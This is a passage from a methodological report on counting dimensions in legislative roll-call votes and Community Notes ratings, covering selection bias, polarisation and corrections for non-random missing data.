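The lower house of the Swiss parliament offers a rare chance to compare published votes with unpublished ones. Since 1994, an electronic system has recorded every member's vote, but for years the parliament published only votes on emergency measures, votes on whole bills, and votes that 30 members asked to have published. For *Selection Effects in Roll Call Votes*, Hug (2006) obtained all the votes from 1995 to 2003, on condition that individual votes stayed confidential.

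Ainsley and colleagues summarise later work on these data in which Hug found that parties were less united in votes that members expected to stay unpublished. The chamber had a comparatively high share of published votes. Ainsley and colleagues list 6,052 votes and put the published share at 66%, but Hug's counts of 945 and 1,171 published votes in the two terms would make it only about 35%.

Hug (2006) studies party unity but notes that estimates of the number of dimensions are likely to be biased too. Less unity in the hidden votes could mean that they contain additional dimensions, or that members vote more haphazardly when a vote is minor and party leaders take little interest. To tell these apart, an analyst would need to test whether the same members vote against their party together from one hidden vote to the next.

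Publication can also change how people vote. *Party pressure in roll call votes* separates this effect from the choice of topics in the Swiss data, which is possible because some votes were published automatically and others on request. It found that members supported more left-wing positions when their votes were public. If everyone moves left by the same amount, the item effects absorb the shift. But if pressure pulls members towards their party's position, it removes the variation that would reveal another dimension. Publishing every vote would then solve the problem of missing votes but could make the remaining disagreement harder to see.

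### Members who stay away

Individual cells can be missing too, because members are absent or choose not to vote. The rate varies greatly between legislatures. *Compensation, Opportunity, and Information* (Fortunato and Provins, 2017) reports that members of the Alabama House took no position on over 24% of recorded votes in 1999–2000, while members of the Wisconsin House missed less than 1%.

Absence hides a dimension when members skip votes that would force them to choose between their party and their voters. Suppose 20 of a party's 100 members want to oppose their leaders on a farm bill, but 15 of them skip the vote. The recorded vote is then 80 with the party and 5 against, so the share of rebels appears to be 6% instead of 20%. If the same members skip every farm bill, most of the evidence for a farm dimension disappears.

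Standard methods treat missing votes as if they carried no information. In *No News Is News*, Rosas, Shomer and Haptonstahl (2015) instead model the decision to vote and the choice of side together, including cases where a member answers to competing principals, such as party leaders and voters. They show with simulated and real data that this can change the conclusions considerably. But they warn that researchers can't choose between the two kinds of model by how well they fit, so they need outside reasons to believe that members are avoiding certain votes.

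Clinton (2012) reviews the evidence from the US Congress in *Using Roll Call Estimates to Test Models of Politics* and concludes that ignoring deliberate abstention probably matters for only a few members, because so few votes are missing. Abstention is therefore unlikely to explain why Congress looks one-dimensional, though it could well affect the number of dimensions estimated for other legislatures.

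### Polarisation lowers the count without any missing votes

All the explanations so far involve missing or altered judgements, or how the analyst groups the votes. *Polarization and Ideology* (Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks, 2014) shows that a wide gap between two parties can also produce a low count of dimensions, even when the agenda is random and everyone votes on everything.

Each simulated legislature had 101 members, as many as the US Senate plus the vice president. The simulations set the true number of dimensions to each whole number from 1 to 10, and also to 15 and 20. Within each party, members' positions followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 on every dimension. The two parties' averages were between 0 and 7 standard deviations apart on up to four dimensions and equal on the rest. In each vote, members chose between a proposal and an existing policy, both placed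 at random. They usually voted for the one closer to their own position but sometimes made mistakes.

Aldrich and colleagues ran 3,600 simulations. For each legislature, they generated 5,000 votes and randomly drew 525 that were not nearly unanimous, matching the average number of recorded votes in a Senate between 1945 and 2010. They analysed each table of votes with a version of NOMINATE and compared the proportional reduction in error with the values for the actual Senate.

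When the parties did not differ, the simulated results looked like the Senate's only with one to three true dimensions. As the parties moved apart, a single dimension explained more of the votes, and additional dimensions improved the fit less. When the parties were three standard deviations apart, the results fell within the Senate's range whether the true number of dimensions was 1 or 15. Even the Senate of 1959–1961, perhaps the least polarised since the war, resembles a simulated one whose parties are three or four standard deviations apart.

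A short calculation shows why this happens. If two equal parties are a distance D apart on each of k dimensions, the gap adds kD²/4 to the variance along the line between them. Every other direction keeps a variance of 1. The table gives the share of total variance along the party line when there are 15 true dimensions.

| Distance between parties | Parties differ on one dimension | Parties differ on four dimensions | Each of the other 14 axes, with four |
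|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 2 | 13% | 26% | 5% |
| 4 | 26% | 55% | 3% |
| 6 | 42% | 73% | 2% |

All 15 dimensions are still present, and members differ as much on the other 14 as before, but those 14 small contributions look negligible next to the single large one. The calculation also shows that the number of issues dividing the parties matters, and in the simulations a single dimension fitted noticeably less well when the parties differed on only one issue.

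An extra axis that explains few additional votes can still be detectable. In a complete table of 101 members and 525 votes, the theoretical detection threshold is a variance of about 0.4% of the noise variance. If the systematic differences together had as much variance as the noise, and each minor axis accounted for 3% of that variance, each would be about seven times the threshold. This calculation treats votes as graded ratings, so it is only a rough guide. Polarisation therefore lowers the count mainly when researchers judge dimensions by the share of votes they explain.

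When party polarisation hides dimensions, the analyst may be able to find them by analysing the same votes in another way. Selective observation needs a different remedy, because when leaders keep a topic off the agenda, the votes that would reveal the dimension don't exist.

Selective participation can also create polarisation in the data. Suppose a population has no parties and two independent traits, each with variance 1, and only people more than one standard deviation from the centre on the first trait take part. The participants form two separate groups, one at each end of that trait. The absence of moderates raises the first trait's variance to about 2.5 and its share of the total from 50% to 72%, which makes the second trait look less important.

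### Looking inside each party

Aldrich and colleagues proposed analysing each party separately, which removes the gap between them. In their simulations, the fit within each party hardly changed as the parties moved apart, and it distinguished a legislature with few dimensions from one with many. But with four true dimensions and strong polarisation, the results tended to suggest three.

Aldrich and colleagues then applied it to the Senate from 1945 to 2010. When they analysed all senators together, a single dimension fitted increasingly well, and by the end of the period a second dimension added almost nothing. Within each party, the fit changed little over time, and recent Senates may even have needed slightly more dimensions. Together, these results looked more like those from a simulated legislature with five dimensions and growing polarisation than those from one with a single dimension,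 though the authors note that this comparison is not a formal test.

The within-party result is uncertain because the simulations assume that votes dividing a party reach the agenda at random, but leaders have good reason to prevent such votes. If they suppress some topics more than others, analysing each party separately can't recover those topics and could still give too low a count of dimensions.

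Analysts can also overestimate the number of dimensions. If party membership explains all the regular patterns in the votes and the rest is random, one dimension will fit poorly within each party, and the votes may appear to have many dimensions. Aldrich and colleagues consider this unlikely because members' positions are quite stable over time, even within parties.

The third problem is that the simulated parties keep the same internal diversity as they move apart. If real parties also became more uniform on the main axis, that axis would explain fewer votes within each party, because members would differ less on it relative to the noise. This is the same loss of variance as in the consultation with distrustful participants. A poor fit with one axis is therefore weak evidence for more dimensions, unless adding a second or third axis clearly improves the predictions.

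### The case that one dimension is real

Poole and Rosenthal believe that voting in Congress really has few dimensions. They found that one or two account for about 90% of individual voting decisions over its history. Most Congresses had one, and some had a second, usually about race and civil rights. None showed strong evidence of a third. They accept that selection bias could occur, but in a passage that Ainsley and colleagues quote, they call this concern "logically correct but empirically irrelevant" because recorded votes in Congress are varied enough.

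The second dimension is good evidence for their view because it shows that their method can find another dimension when an issue divides members across party lines, and that agenda control did not keep such an issue out of the record. The main axis also seems fairly robust to selection. Clinton simulated a one-dimensional legislature of 51 members in which an agenda setter prevented certain votes. Members' estimated positions still had a correlation of at least 0.96 with their true ones, though some moderate members were hard to tell apart when voting was almost free of error. This supports using the main axis to rank members, but a one-dimensional simulation can't test whether agenda control hides a second dimension.

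The high share of correct predictions is much weaker evidence. Talbert and Potoski cite a calculation by the political scientist James Snyder, who found that one well-chosen dimension can correctly predict 78% to 87% of votes even if there are two to four dimensions. One dimension predicts about as well in most studies of Congress.

Much of the dispute is about what it means for issues to fall on the same dimension. Civil rights and abortion each once formed a separate dimension, and both now fall on the main one. Members' views on these issues may have become more closely tied to their views on the economy, in which case a member's economic position is now enough to predict the rest, and the number of dimensions has fallen. Alternatively, each party may have adopted a common position while its members kept their separate views. Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge that the pooled voting record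 can't distinguish these explanations.

Aldrich and colleagues cite studies by Jeffery Jenkins of the Confederate Congress, which had no strong parties during the American Civil War. The stable, low-dimensional voting pattern largely disappeared there. Studies of state legislatures without strong two-party systems found much the same. These findings suggest that low dimensionality depends on parties and doesn't come automatically from how politicians think. They don't show whether parties produce it by choosing which issues come to a vote, by pressuring members, or by bringing together people who already agree.

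Asking legislators confidentially about a fixed set of proposals, including ones that leaders had kept from a vote, would give better evidence. If one dimension still predicted their answers within each party, and adding dimensions did not improve predictions of answers left out of the fit, their views would themselves be low-dimensional. If more dimensions appeared, the analyst could repeat the count using only the proposals that had reached a vote. A lower count would suggest that agenda control had hidden some dimensions. If the count stayed the same, comparing the private answers with the same members' public votes would show whether party pressure had removed the extra dimensions from the votes.

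## One axis or two in Community Notes

Contributors to Community Notes mostly choose what they judge, whereas party leaders decide much of what legislators vote on. In this fact-checking system on X, volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. To apply that rule, X uses a single axis to estimate who disagrees with whom. X releases the ratings, so outsiders can test whether one axis is enough.

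### How the model decides which notes to publish

The model is the first section's formula with a single product. It codes the three answers as 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts the rating that person u gives note n as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ.

Here μ is the overall mean, iᵤ the rater's generosity and iₙ the note's general helpfulness. A recommender system would use the product of positions, fᵤfₙ, to show people what they are likely to enjoy. X instead uses it to discount one-sided support, and bases its decision mainly on iₙ. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which a note needs an iₙ of at least 0.40.

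The fit minimises the squared error plus a penalty of 0.15 times the square of each average effect and 0.03 times the square of each position. Explaining ratings through positions therefore adds a smaller penalty than explaining them through helpfulness. Suppose ten people rate a note helpful, and the model would otherwise have predicted 0.5 for each. If all ten have position 0.7, the best fit gives the note a position of about 0.50 and an iₙ of only 0.14, so X doesn't publish it. If five are at 0.7 and five at −0.7, no position for the note can explain their agreement, so its iₙ rises to 0.49 and X publishes it.

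### Why the designers chose one dimension

Wojcik and colleagues used one dimension to avoid overfitting their small dataset. After they dropped notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten, they had 124,241 ratings of 7,088 notes by 3,261 people. A second dimension would have required estimating another position for each note and rater, 10,349 in all, or one for about every twelve ratings. They also said that more dimensions made the results harder to interpret and replicate. They expected to add dimensions as the number of contributors grew.

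In their test, a second dimension lowered the error on held-out ratings from 0.076 to 0.073. They label these figures root mean squared errors, but 0.076 would be implausibly small for ratings between 0 and 1. Later studies suggest the figures are mean squared errors, in which case the second dimension removed about 4% of the error. X has since added separate models for some topics and groups of people, but each still uses one axis.

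### The refit on 212.9 million ratings

In September 2026, Andreou and Sirivianos reported a two-axis fit to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million people. Each person had given about 200 ratings on average, compared with 38 in the 2022 data. The notes' fitted positions had singular values of 717 and 619, so the first axis accounted for 57% of their variance and the second for 43%.

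Andreou and Sirivianos show that two singular values of similar size are not good evidence for two dimensions. They shuffled the rating values among the same pairs of people and notes, which destroyed any real pattern, and fitted two axes again. The variance still split 50/50. An axis fitted to noise can account for as much variance as a real one, so they judge axes by how well they predict held-out ratings. On the shuffled ratings, the two axes predicted no better than average effects alone.

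They held out 2% of the real ratings and fitted models of different sizes to the rest. They tested three axes only on a later, smaller release from July 2026. X keeps only its latest release online, so nobody can now download the June ratings to repeat the larger fit. The table gives root mean squared errors.

| Number of axes | July release, 55.7 million ratings | June release, 212.9 million ratings |
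|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3771 | 0.3759 |
| One | 0.3085 | 0.2936 |
| Two | 0.2899 | 0.2784 |
| Three | 0.2892 | not completed |

The second axis lowers the squared error by about 12% in the July data and 10% in the June data. A study of ratings from 2024, discussed below, implies a reduction of 13%. All three reductions are much larger than the 4% in 2022. This fits the designers' expectation that more data would justify more dimensions, but the topics and raters have also changed.

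The third axis is harder to judge. Its gain is only 0.0008, measured on one split of the data. Over five random splits, the second axis's gain ranged from 0.015 to 0.030. Each split held out about a million ratings, so chance differences between the held-out sets can't explain that range, and much of it probably comes from the fitting. Training length also changed the one-axis model's error on the June ratings, from 0.2936 when training stopped early to 0.3022 after 300 rounds, a difference about ten times the third axis's gain. The evidence therefore supports at least two dimensions but doesn't settle whether there is a third.

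Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the first axis as left against right, because notes about immigration, elections and climate divide people strongly along it. They interpret the second as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID and Ukraine lie furthest out on it. They did not directly measure anyone's politics or trust. People with at least 50 ratings form two camps on the first axis but vary continuously on the second.

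### Carrying the second dimension to new topics

A second axis could improve predictions without reflecting a general viewpoint. It might only record that some people like COVID notes, or that some notes are more contentious than others. Andreou and Sirivianos tested this by leaving out the two topics that lie furthest along the second axis:

1. They fitted two axes to 45.9 million ratings from eight other topics, such as elections, guns and scams.
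2. They fixed every rater's position at its estimate from those topics.
3. For COVID and Ukraine separately, they used a random half of the ratings to estimate the notes' positions.
4. They predicted the other half.

| Topic left out | Average effects only | With the first axis | With both axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID and vaccines | 0.3835 | 0.3348 | 0.2705 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 0.3831 | 0.3517 | 0.2822 |

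On both topics, the second axis lowers the error more than the first does. When Andreou and Sirivianos shuffled the second-axis positions among raters, the axis made predictions slightly worse. The improvement therefore depends on which rater has which position, not on having an extra number for each note.

A liking for COVID notes can't explain this result, because the raters' positions came from other topics. Contentiousness can't explain it either, because the model has to predict who will like a given note as well as how much the note divides people. For the same reason, the test makes it unlikely that the axis reflects exposure rather than values.

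The test shows that the direction that best separates people on the other eight topics is not enough for these two topics. It doesn't show that COVID notes by themselves need two axes, because a single axis running diagonally between the two axes might predict those notes almost as well.

The test also doesn't show that the second dimension is trust in institutions. The second axis from the eight topics correlates only weakly with both axes of the main fit, at −0.26 and 0.26. Its singular value is 489, close to the first axis's 541, so the data barely determine how to rotate the pair. A stable taste in notes, such as a preference for a neutral tone, would also carry over from topic to topic, but it isn't a value in the ordinary sense.

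### What a single axis leaves out

The number of axes could affect which notes readers see. Andreou and Sirivianos took the 20% of notes that divide raters least on the first axis, kept those with at least 100 ratings, and sorted them by distance from the centre of the second axis. X had published 71.5% of the notes nearest the centre but 11.7% of those furthest from it. The minimum matters because notes far out on the second axis get fewer ratings, and X rarely publishes notes with few ratings. Without the minimum, the published share falls from 45.8% of the notes nearest the centre to 2.7% of those furthest from it.

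Notes farther from the centre of the second axis have lower estimated general helpfulness, and the drop is about as large in the two-axis fit as in the one-axis fit. Andreou and Sirivianos therefore don't conclude that X suppresses good notes because its model lacks an axis. Some of the notes may simply be less helpful, and under the current rule a two-axis model wouldn't publish them either. But the one-axis model doesn't show that people at one end of the second axis find these notes helpful. In that model, they appear only as mildly divisive notes with below-average appeal.

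A second axis could make the rule stricter. In the earlier example, five people on each side of the first axis all rated a note helpful, and X published it. Suppose all ten people trust institutions. A two-axis model could attribute their agreement to that shared position, which would lower the note's iₙ and might keep it unpublished. Alternatively, X could accept agreement across either divide and would then publish more notes. The number of dimensions in the data doesn't determine which rule is better.

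### One, two and 200

Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, defend keeping one axis. They argue that one dimension explains most voting in Congress, and that extra axes may absorb noise when each person rates fewer than 1% of notes. The Congress comparison is weak evidence, for the reasons given in the previous section, and their own results partly contradict the case for one axis. On 45 million ratings from 2024, a second axis lowered the mean squared error on held-out ratings from 0.082 to 0.071. Their proposed change to the model, which gives more weight to raters who track a note's general helpfulness, produced a much smaller improvement.

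Another of their experiments supports the worry about noise. They estimated new notes' helpfulness from small random samples of ratings, then compared these estimates with the same model's estimates once most ratings had arrived. The table gives the standard model's mean squared error, with estimates rescaled to variance 1.

| Ratings per note | One axis | Two axes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.818 | 0.961 |
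| 40 | 0.249 | 0.275 |
| 160 | 0.073 | 0.066 |

When a note has few ratings, the one-axis model's estimates are closer to their eventual values than the two-axis model's are to theirs. The median note in Andreou and Sirivianos's fit has 37 ratings, so X may have a reason to keep one axis even though two axes predict individual ratings better. However, this comparison only measures how quickly each model's estimates settle, and estimates can settle quickly on wrong values.

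In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (January 2026), Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs gave every person and note 200 dimensions to measure how similar raters are to one another. They wanted to know whether, once X publishes a note, people who usually agree with its writer react differently from people who usually disagree.

Their model has about 156 million coordinates for 34.6 million ratings, more than four per rating. They used no penalty and judged the model by how well it reproduced the ratings it was fitted to, because they didn't intend to predict new ones. By the parameter count in the second section, about 45 dimensions would give the model as many free parameters as ratings, so its close fit is not evidence that people disagree in 200 ways. The main component of the notes' positions also follows X's single axis closely, with an R² of 0.79.

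The choices of 1, 2 and 200 dimensions are compatible because they served different purposes. X uses one axis because it has to make stable publication decisions, often from few ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos tried up to three axes, and two was the smallest number that captured nearly all the disagreement they could predict. Chuai and colleagues chose 200 dimensions to allow a detailed description of raters, and didn't estimate how many of those dimensions were real.

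### Could selection have changed the count?

All these results come from ratings that people chose to give. Wojcik and colleagues report that contributors found most of the notes they rated while using Twitter normally, so people who followed a post's author were much more likely to rate notes on it. The fits use only observed ratings, so choosing notes based on one's position shouldn't add axes, but it can hide them, because some axes show up more in some topics than in others. Notes on immigration, elections and guns divide people almost entirely along the first axis, while notes on Ukraine and on Israel and Gaza spread about equally along both. The second axis would have been harder to find if contributors had mostly avoided notes about the wars, and a third could be hidden in topics that they do avoid.

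Selection could inflate the number of axes if people rate a note only when they react strongly. As an earlier section showed, this can create a false axis that tracks either the square of people's positions on a real axis or their generosity as raters. The topic-transfer test can't rule out such an axis, because people would carry the same habits from topic to topic. But Andreou and Sirivianos report some evidence against it. Among people with at least 50 ratings, the square of the first-axis position and the rater's generosity together explain only 9.6% of the variance in second-axis positions. The corresponding figure for notes with at least 50 ratings is 1.8%. Errors in the estimated positions may lower these figures, but simple forms of this bias probably don't account for most of the second axis. The much weaker third axis could still come from selection.

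A small minority of contributors also gave most of the ratings. The top 1% of raters gave 23.1%, and the top 10% gave 61.5%. The Gini coefficient is 0.718, on a scale where 0 means everyone rated equally often and 1 means one person gave every rating. Held-out error gives each rating equal weight, so a dimension that divides occasional raters has little influence on the result and may be missed. A dimension that matters mainly to the busiest raters can look more predictive than it would if each person had equal weight. Averaging the error within each person first, then across people, would show how much this weighting matters.

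Andreou and Sirivianos filtered out occasional raters using the same minimums as the designers, five ratings per note and ten per rater. In the 2022 data, those minimums kept 77% of the ratings but only 43% of the raters. This lowers the estimated number of dimensions if the excluded raters disagree in ways the remaining raters don't. X's 2022 procedure also removed raters whose early ratings matched the provisional outcome less than 66% of the time. Raters who often disagree with the outcome of a one-axis model may be the ones who would reveal a second axis, so this filter could hide that axis in X's own fits.

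The penalty on positions also tends to lower the estimated number of axes, because it pulls people with few ratings towards zero on both axes. A rough calculation suggests that this effect is small. From the singular values, the average squared position of a note is about 0.22 on the first axis and 0.16 on the second. For someone who has rated ten typical notes, these add up to 2.2 and 1.6. The penalty is 0.03, so it shrinks that person's position by only 1% or 2%. The pull is stronger on people who mostly rate notes near the centre. A penalty this light also does little to suppress false axes, which may be why longer training made the one-axis model's predictions worse.

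Language could hide more dimensions than any of these. The refit pools notes in many languages, and most people presumably rate only notes they can read. In the second section's example, one axis could fit both people who judged only tax and people who judged only policing, even if views on the two topics were unrelated. Similarly, one pair of axes could describe American, French and Japanese disagreements that have little to do with each other. Bilingual raters limit this problem, but fitting each language separately would be a better test. The topic-transfer test doesn't help much, because its mostly English keywords assigned only 21% of notes to a topic.

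X's decisions about which notes to publish also affect which ratings exist. Chuai and colleagues found that publishing a note immediately raises the number of new ratings by 39.3%. X seldom publishes notes that split people on the second axis, so those notes rarely get this boost. Among notes that barely divide people on the first axis, those with the most extreme positions on the second average 58 ratings, compared with 118 for those nearest the centre. A one-axis publishing rule may reduce the evidence for a second axis, although part of the gap must have the reverse cause, because a note needs ratings before X can publish it.

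Incentives may have reduced recorded disagreement too. Since September 2022, contributors' right to write notes has depended on how often their ratings match each note's eventual outcome. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that contributors in the smaller camp moved towards the centre of X's axis after the change. The share of their ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other contributors'. Both changes would lower the estimated number of dimensions.

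Among 1,202 people active before and after the rule, the correlation between their ratings and the product of positions fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Alimohammadi and colleagues attribute the drop to strategic conformity. But they used a one-axis model throughout, which would also fit worse if disagreement had spread to a second axis. Comparing one-axis and two-axis fits from before and after the rule would help separate the two explanations.

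In both the main comparison and the topic-transfer test, Andreou and Sirivianos drew their held-out ratings at random from the same self-selected ratings. Such tests can't reveal disagreements that people avoid or never record (see the section on cross-validation). A stronger test would score the one-axis and two-axis models on how people sampled by X rated notes they had not chosen. Some suitable data may already exist, since *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) uses grades from population-sampled raters to compare rules for publishing notes.

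## Correcting for selective observation

Analysts can correct for selective observation by weighting the ratings, modelling which ratings are missing together with the ratings themselves, or asking people to judge randomly chosen items. Researchers have mostly tested these remedies by how well they predict ratings, but a method can predict ratings more accurately and still use the wrong number of dimensions.

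### Weighting ratings by their observation probability

The usual held-out error gives each cell a weight equal to its observation probability πᵢⱼ, as the section on cross-validation showed. Dividing each squared error by πᵢⱼ cancels that weight. For n people and m items, Ma and Chen (2019), in *Missing Not at Random in Matrix Completion*, use

(1/nm) Σ (Yᵢⱼ − M̂ᵢⱼ)² / πᵢⱼ,

where the sum covers only the observed cells. A cell enters the sum with probability πᵢⱼ and then counts 1/πᵢⱼ times, so on average every cell counts once. If noise doesn't influence which cells enter the data, the expected value is the plain average of (Mᵢⱼ − M̂ᵢⱼ)² over the whole matrix, plus the noise variance. An analyst needs exactly this quantity to count the predictive dimensions of the complete matrix.

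On the platform where half the statements are religious but only 5% of the ratings are, each economic rating gets a relative weight of 0.5/0.95, or 0.53, and each religious rating gets 0.5/0.05, or 10. The held-out error becomes 1.175 for one axis and 1.105 for two, the same as the averages over all cells, so cross-validation now chooses two axes instead of one. But because 5% of the ratings now carry half the total weight, the weighted error is only about as precise as an unweighted one from a fifth as many ratings.

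An analyst can also weight the fit itself, though the case for doing so is weaker. If the model has enough axes and noise doesn't affect selection, an unweighted fit already estimates M, and weights mainly make it less stable. If the model has too few axes, an unweighted fit yields the axes that best describe the cells people judge most often, and may fit the other cells worse than necessary. An analyst can fit each number of axes with and without weights and compare the weighted held-out errors.

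In a zero-filled table, the equivalent correction is to divide each rating by its own observation probability instead of the overall rate. This removes the false dimensions that uneven exposure creates, such as the copy of the strong dimension that appears when the running example has two exposure groups.

But weighting increases the noise. The observation probabilities in that example are 3.6% and 0.4%, so the average of 1/π is 139, compared with 50 if every cell had a 2% chance. This raises the smallest detectable variance from 0.066 to about 0.18 per cell. The strong dimension, at 0.3, is still detectable, but the weak one, at 0.03, is now even further below the threshold. The corrected count is therefore one, although the rank is two. Weighting can correct inflation from uneven exposure, but it can't make up for having few ratings, and usually makes that problem worse.

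### Where weighting fails

A cell with no chance of being observed never enters the sum, so no weight can represent it. Ma and Chen acknowledge that their theory fails for such cells, and give the example of a medical measurement that applies only to women and so never appears in a man's record. On an opinion platform, these cells arise when the software never shows some statements to some users.

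Agarwal and colleagues fill such cells by relying on low rank instead of weights. To predict Ana's rating of a statement she could never have seen, their method finds people who rated both that statement and a set of other statements that Ana rated. It finds a combination of their ratings that reproduces Ana's on the shared set, then applies the same combination to their ratings of the statement she didn't see. This works only if everything that would shape her missing rating also affects the ratings she gave. If views on religion don't affect ratings of economic statements, no method can place someone on the religious axis from economic ratings alone. The method improves predictions but doesn't test the number of dimensions, because it assumes low rank.

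Very small probabilities are also a problem because they produce very large weights. Under Mao and colleagues' estimates for the Yahoo music ratings, one rating in the rarest kind of cell would count as much as 24,000 in the most common kind. A single careless rating could then determine whether an extra axis seems to help. Mao and colleagues reduce this risk by re-estimating the probabilities under a tighter bound, which rules out extreme weights. The bounded probabilities are wrong for the rarest cells, so some of the original bias returns.

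The most serious problem for counting dimensions arises when people react to an item before deciding whether to record a rating. The right weight is 1/h(y), where h(y) is the chance of recording a reaction y. Two people with the same systematic rating M of an item can need different weights because their reactions differ. Methods that estimate one probability per cell instead use g(M), the average of h over all the reactions a person might have had. Dividing by g(M) makes every cell count equally, but the mean recorded rating in a cell is still M + s² g′(M)/g(M). Weighting therefore doesn't remove any false dimension in those means, and weighted cross-validation on the same kind of data will tend to keep it. If people never record some reactions, as when they press a button only for things they like, h(y) is zero for those reactions and the right weights don't exist.

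### Estimating the probabilities

Outside designed studies, nobody knows the observation probabilities. Ma and Chen estimate them from the table of filled and empty cells, which itself has no gaps:

1. Code each observed cell as 1 and each empty cell as 0.
2. Assume that every cell has a hidden score, and that an S-shaped curve turns the score into an observation probability.
3. Find the scores that make the pattern of ones and zeros most probable, while limiting both the largest score and the sum of the score table's singular values.
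4. Divide each squared error in the rating model by the estimated probability.

Limiting the singular values amounts to assuming that a few patterns, such as watching thrillers or watching documentaries, mostly explain which items people rate. Ma and Chen prove that the weighted error approaches the error over all cells as the table grows, but their bound shrinks slowly, since halving its main term takes sixteen times as many people and sixteen times as many items. They also assume that cells enter the data independently, which fails when rating one post leads a person to the next.

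They tested the weights on Coat, a set of clothing ratings from 290 people on 300 items. Its test ratings are for randomly assigned items, so a method's error on them measures how well it predicts the complete matrix. The table gives mean squared errors for six ways of filling in the missing ratings.

| Method | Without weights | With estimated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic matrix factorization | 1.000 | 0.999 |
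| SVD | 1.203 | 1.202 |
| SVD++ | 1.208 | 1.248 |
| Soft-Impute | 1.064 | 0.998 |
| Max-norm | 1.168 | 1.471 |
| Weighted trace norm | 1.396 | 1.396 |

Weighting clearly helped one method, hurt two and made almost no difference to the other three. It helped more often on MovieLens 100K, a set of 100,000 film ratings, but its test ratings were for films people had chosen to rate.

Later comparisons are also discouraging. Chen and colleagues found that the related method of Mao and colleagues was slightly better than unweighted Soft-Impute in simulations with plentiful data, no better in other simulations, and worse on MovieLens. In simulations by Agarwal and colleagues, weighted Soft-Impute recovered the true spread of ratings when the gaps were random, was noticeably biased when they were uneven, and did much worse when some cells could never be observed. They conclude that such corrections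 are "not particularly effective".

These tests measure prediction error. In the simulations by Mao and colleagues described earlier, weighting didn't bring the estimated rank closer to the true rank. But the penalty probably caused most of the overestimate, so the result is weak evidence about weighting in a held-out comparison, where weighting has a clearer justification.

### Modelling the ratings and the gaps together

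A joint model learns about people and items from both the ratings and the pattern of missing ratings. *Probabilistic Matrix Factorization with Non-random Missing Data* (2014) presents an early example, which outperformed a version that ignored selection. Chen and colleagues developed a more flexible model that lets the number of dimensions differ between the ratings and the pattern of missing ratings.

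1. The rating that person i gives item j is a person effect plus K₁ products of positions, plus noise.
2. The chance that the rating exists is an S-shaped function of another person effect plus K₂ products of positions.
3. Each person has one joint position on r axes. The K₁ positions for ratings and the K₂ positions for observation are both weighted sums of these r numbers. Items have a joint position on s axes, which works the same way.
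4. The software first fits the ratings and the gaps separately, then combines the two sets of positions into a starting point for the joint fit.
5. The joint fit minimises a weighted sum of the squared error on the ratings and the misfit to the pattern of gaps.

If ratings and observation share no dimensions, r equals K₁ + K₂. Each shared dimension lowers r by one, so the number of shared dimensions is K₁ + K₂ − r for people and K₁ + K₂ − s for items.

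Chen and colleagues applied the model to MovieLens 100K after dropping films with fewer than ten ratings. That left 97,953 ratings of 1,152 films by 943 users, about 9% of the possible user-film pairs. Cross-validation gave the following numbers.

| | Users | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions for ratings (K₁) | 8 | 8 |
| Dimensions for observation (K₂) | 10 | 10 |
| Joint dimensions (r and s) | 12 | 10 |
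| Shared dimensions | 6 | 8 |

The typical error on held-out ratings was more than 0.02 stars lower than with any competing method, including the same rating model fitted alone. So which films people rate carries information about how they rate them. But people had also chosen to give the held-out ratings, so the gain may not extend to films they avoid.

Chen and colleagues chose K₁ = 8 by ordinary cross-validation on the ratings alone and kept it fixed in the joint fit, so the joint model could not correct any effect of selection on the number of value dimensions. An analyst who wants a corrected count would have to refit the joint model for several values of K₁ and compare them, ideally on random test ratings. This might reveal a weak value dimension that also influences what people choose to rate, because the pattern of missing ratings would help to locate people on it. But in a sparse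 table, that pattern carries only about as much information as the ratings, so the help is limited.

The count of eight is also not quite comparable with other counts in this report, because the model includes person effects but no item effects. One of the eight dimensions therefore probably reflects that some films are better liked than others, which would leave about seven dimensions of disagreement. The 12 joint dimensions are even less suitable as a count of values, because four of them affect only whether people rate a film, for example through which films their streaming service offers.

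The six shared dimensions are not false either. Someone who dislikes horror films both avoids them and rates them badly, so a real dislike would appear as a shared dimension. A dimension that affects only the ratings could still be an artefact of how people record their reactions, but the theory behind the joint model excludes this by assuming that noise in the ratings is independent of which ratings are missing.

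### Songs people chose and songs they were given

Random assignment removes the need to model how people choose items. In August and September 2006, users of Yahoo's LaunchCast internet radio could join a study in which each person rated ten songs drawn at random from a fixed set of 1,000. The researchers provided a 30-second clip of each song. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2007) compared these ratings with those the same people had given during normal use of the service.

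Four-star and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the random songs. The survey setting doesn't seem to explain this, because in about 1,700 cases a person happened to rate the same song in both places, and the two ratings were mostly similar.

Marlin and colleagues measured the selection using data from 400 users. For each star rating, they divided the share of all user-song pairs recorded with that rating in the ordinary data by the share of randomly chosen songs that received it. This gives the chance that a song a user would give that rating has a rating in the ordinary data. They also asked participants how often they rate songs they love, hate or feel neutral about. The table pairs each star rating with the nearest survey answer.

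| Rating | Estimated chance of being recorded | Users who say they rate such songs "very often" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (hate) | 1.4% | 78% |
| 2 (don't like) | 1.1% | 64% |
| 3 (neutral) | 2.7% | 37% |
| 4 (like) | 6.3% | 73% |
| 5 (love) | 22.5% | 94% |

People say they are much more likely to rate songs they hate than songs they feel neutral about. Yet in the ordinary data, one-star ratings are only half as likely to appear as three-star ones, probably because the station adapts to its listeners and seldom plays them music they hate. Both the station and its listeners therefore shaped the data, and a survey about rating habits would have given a misleading picture of it.

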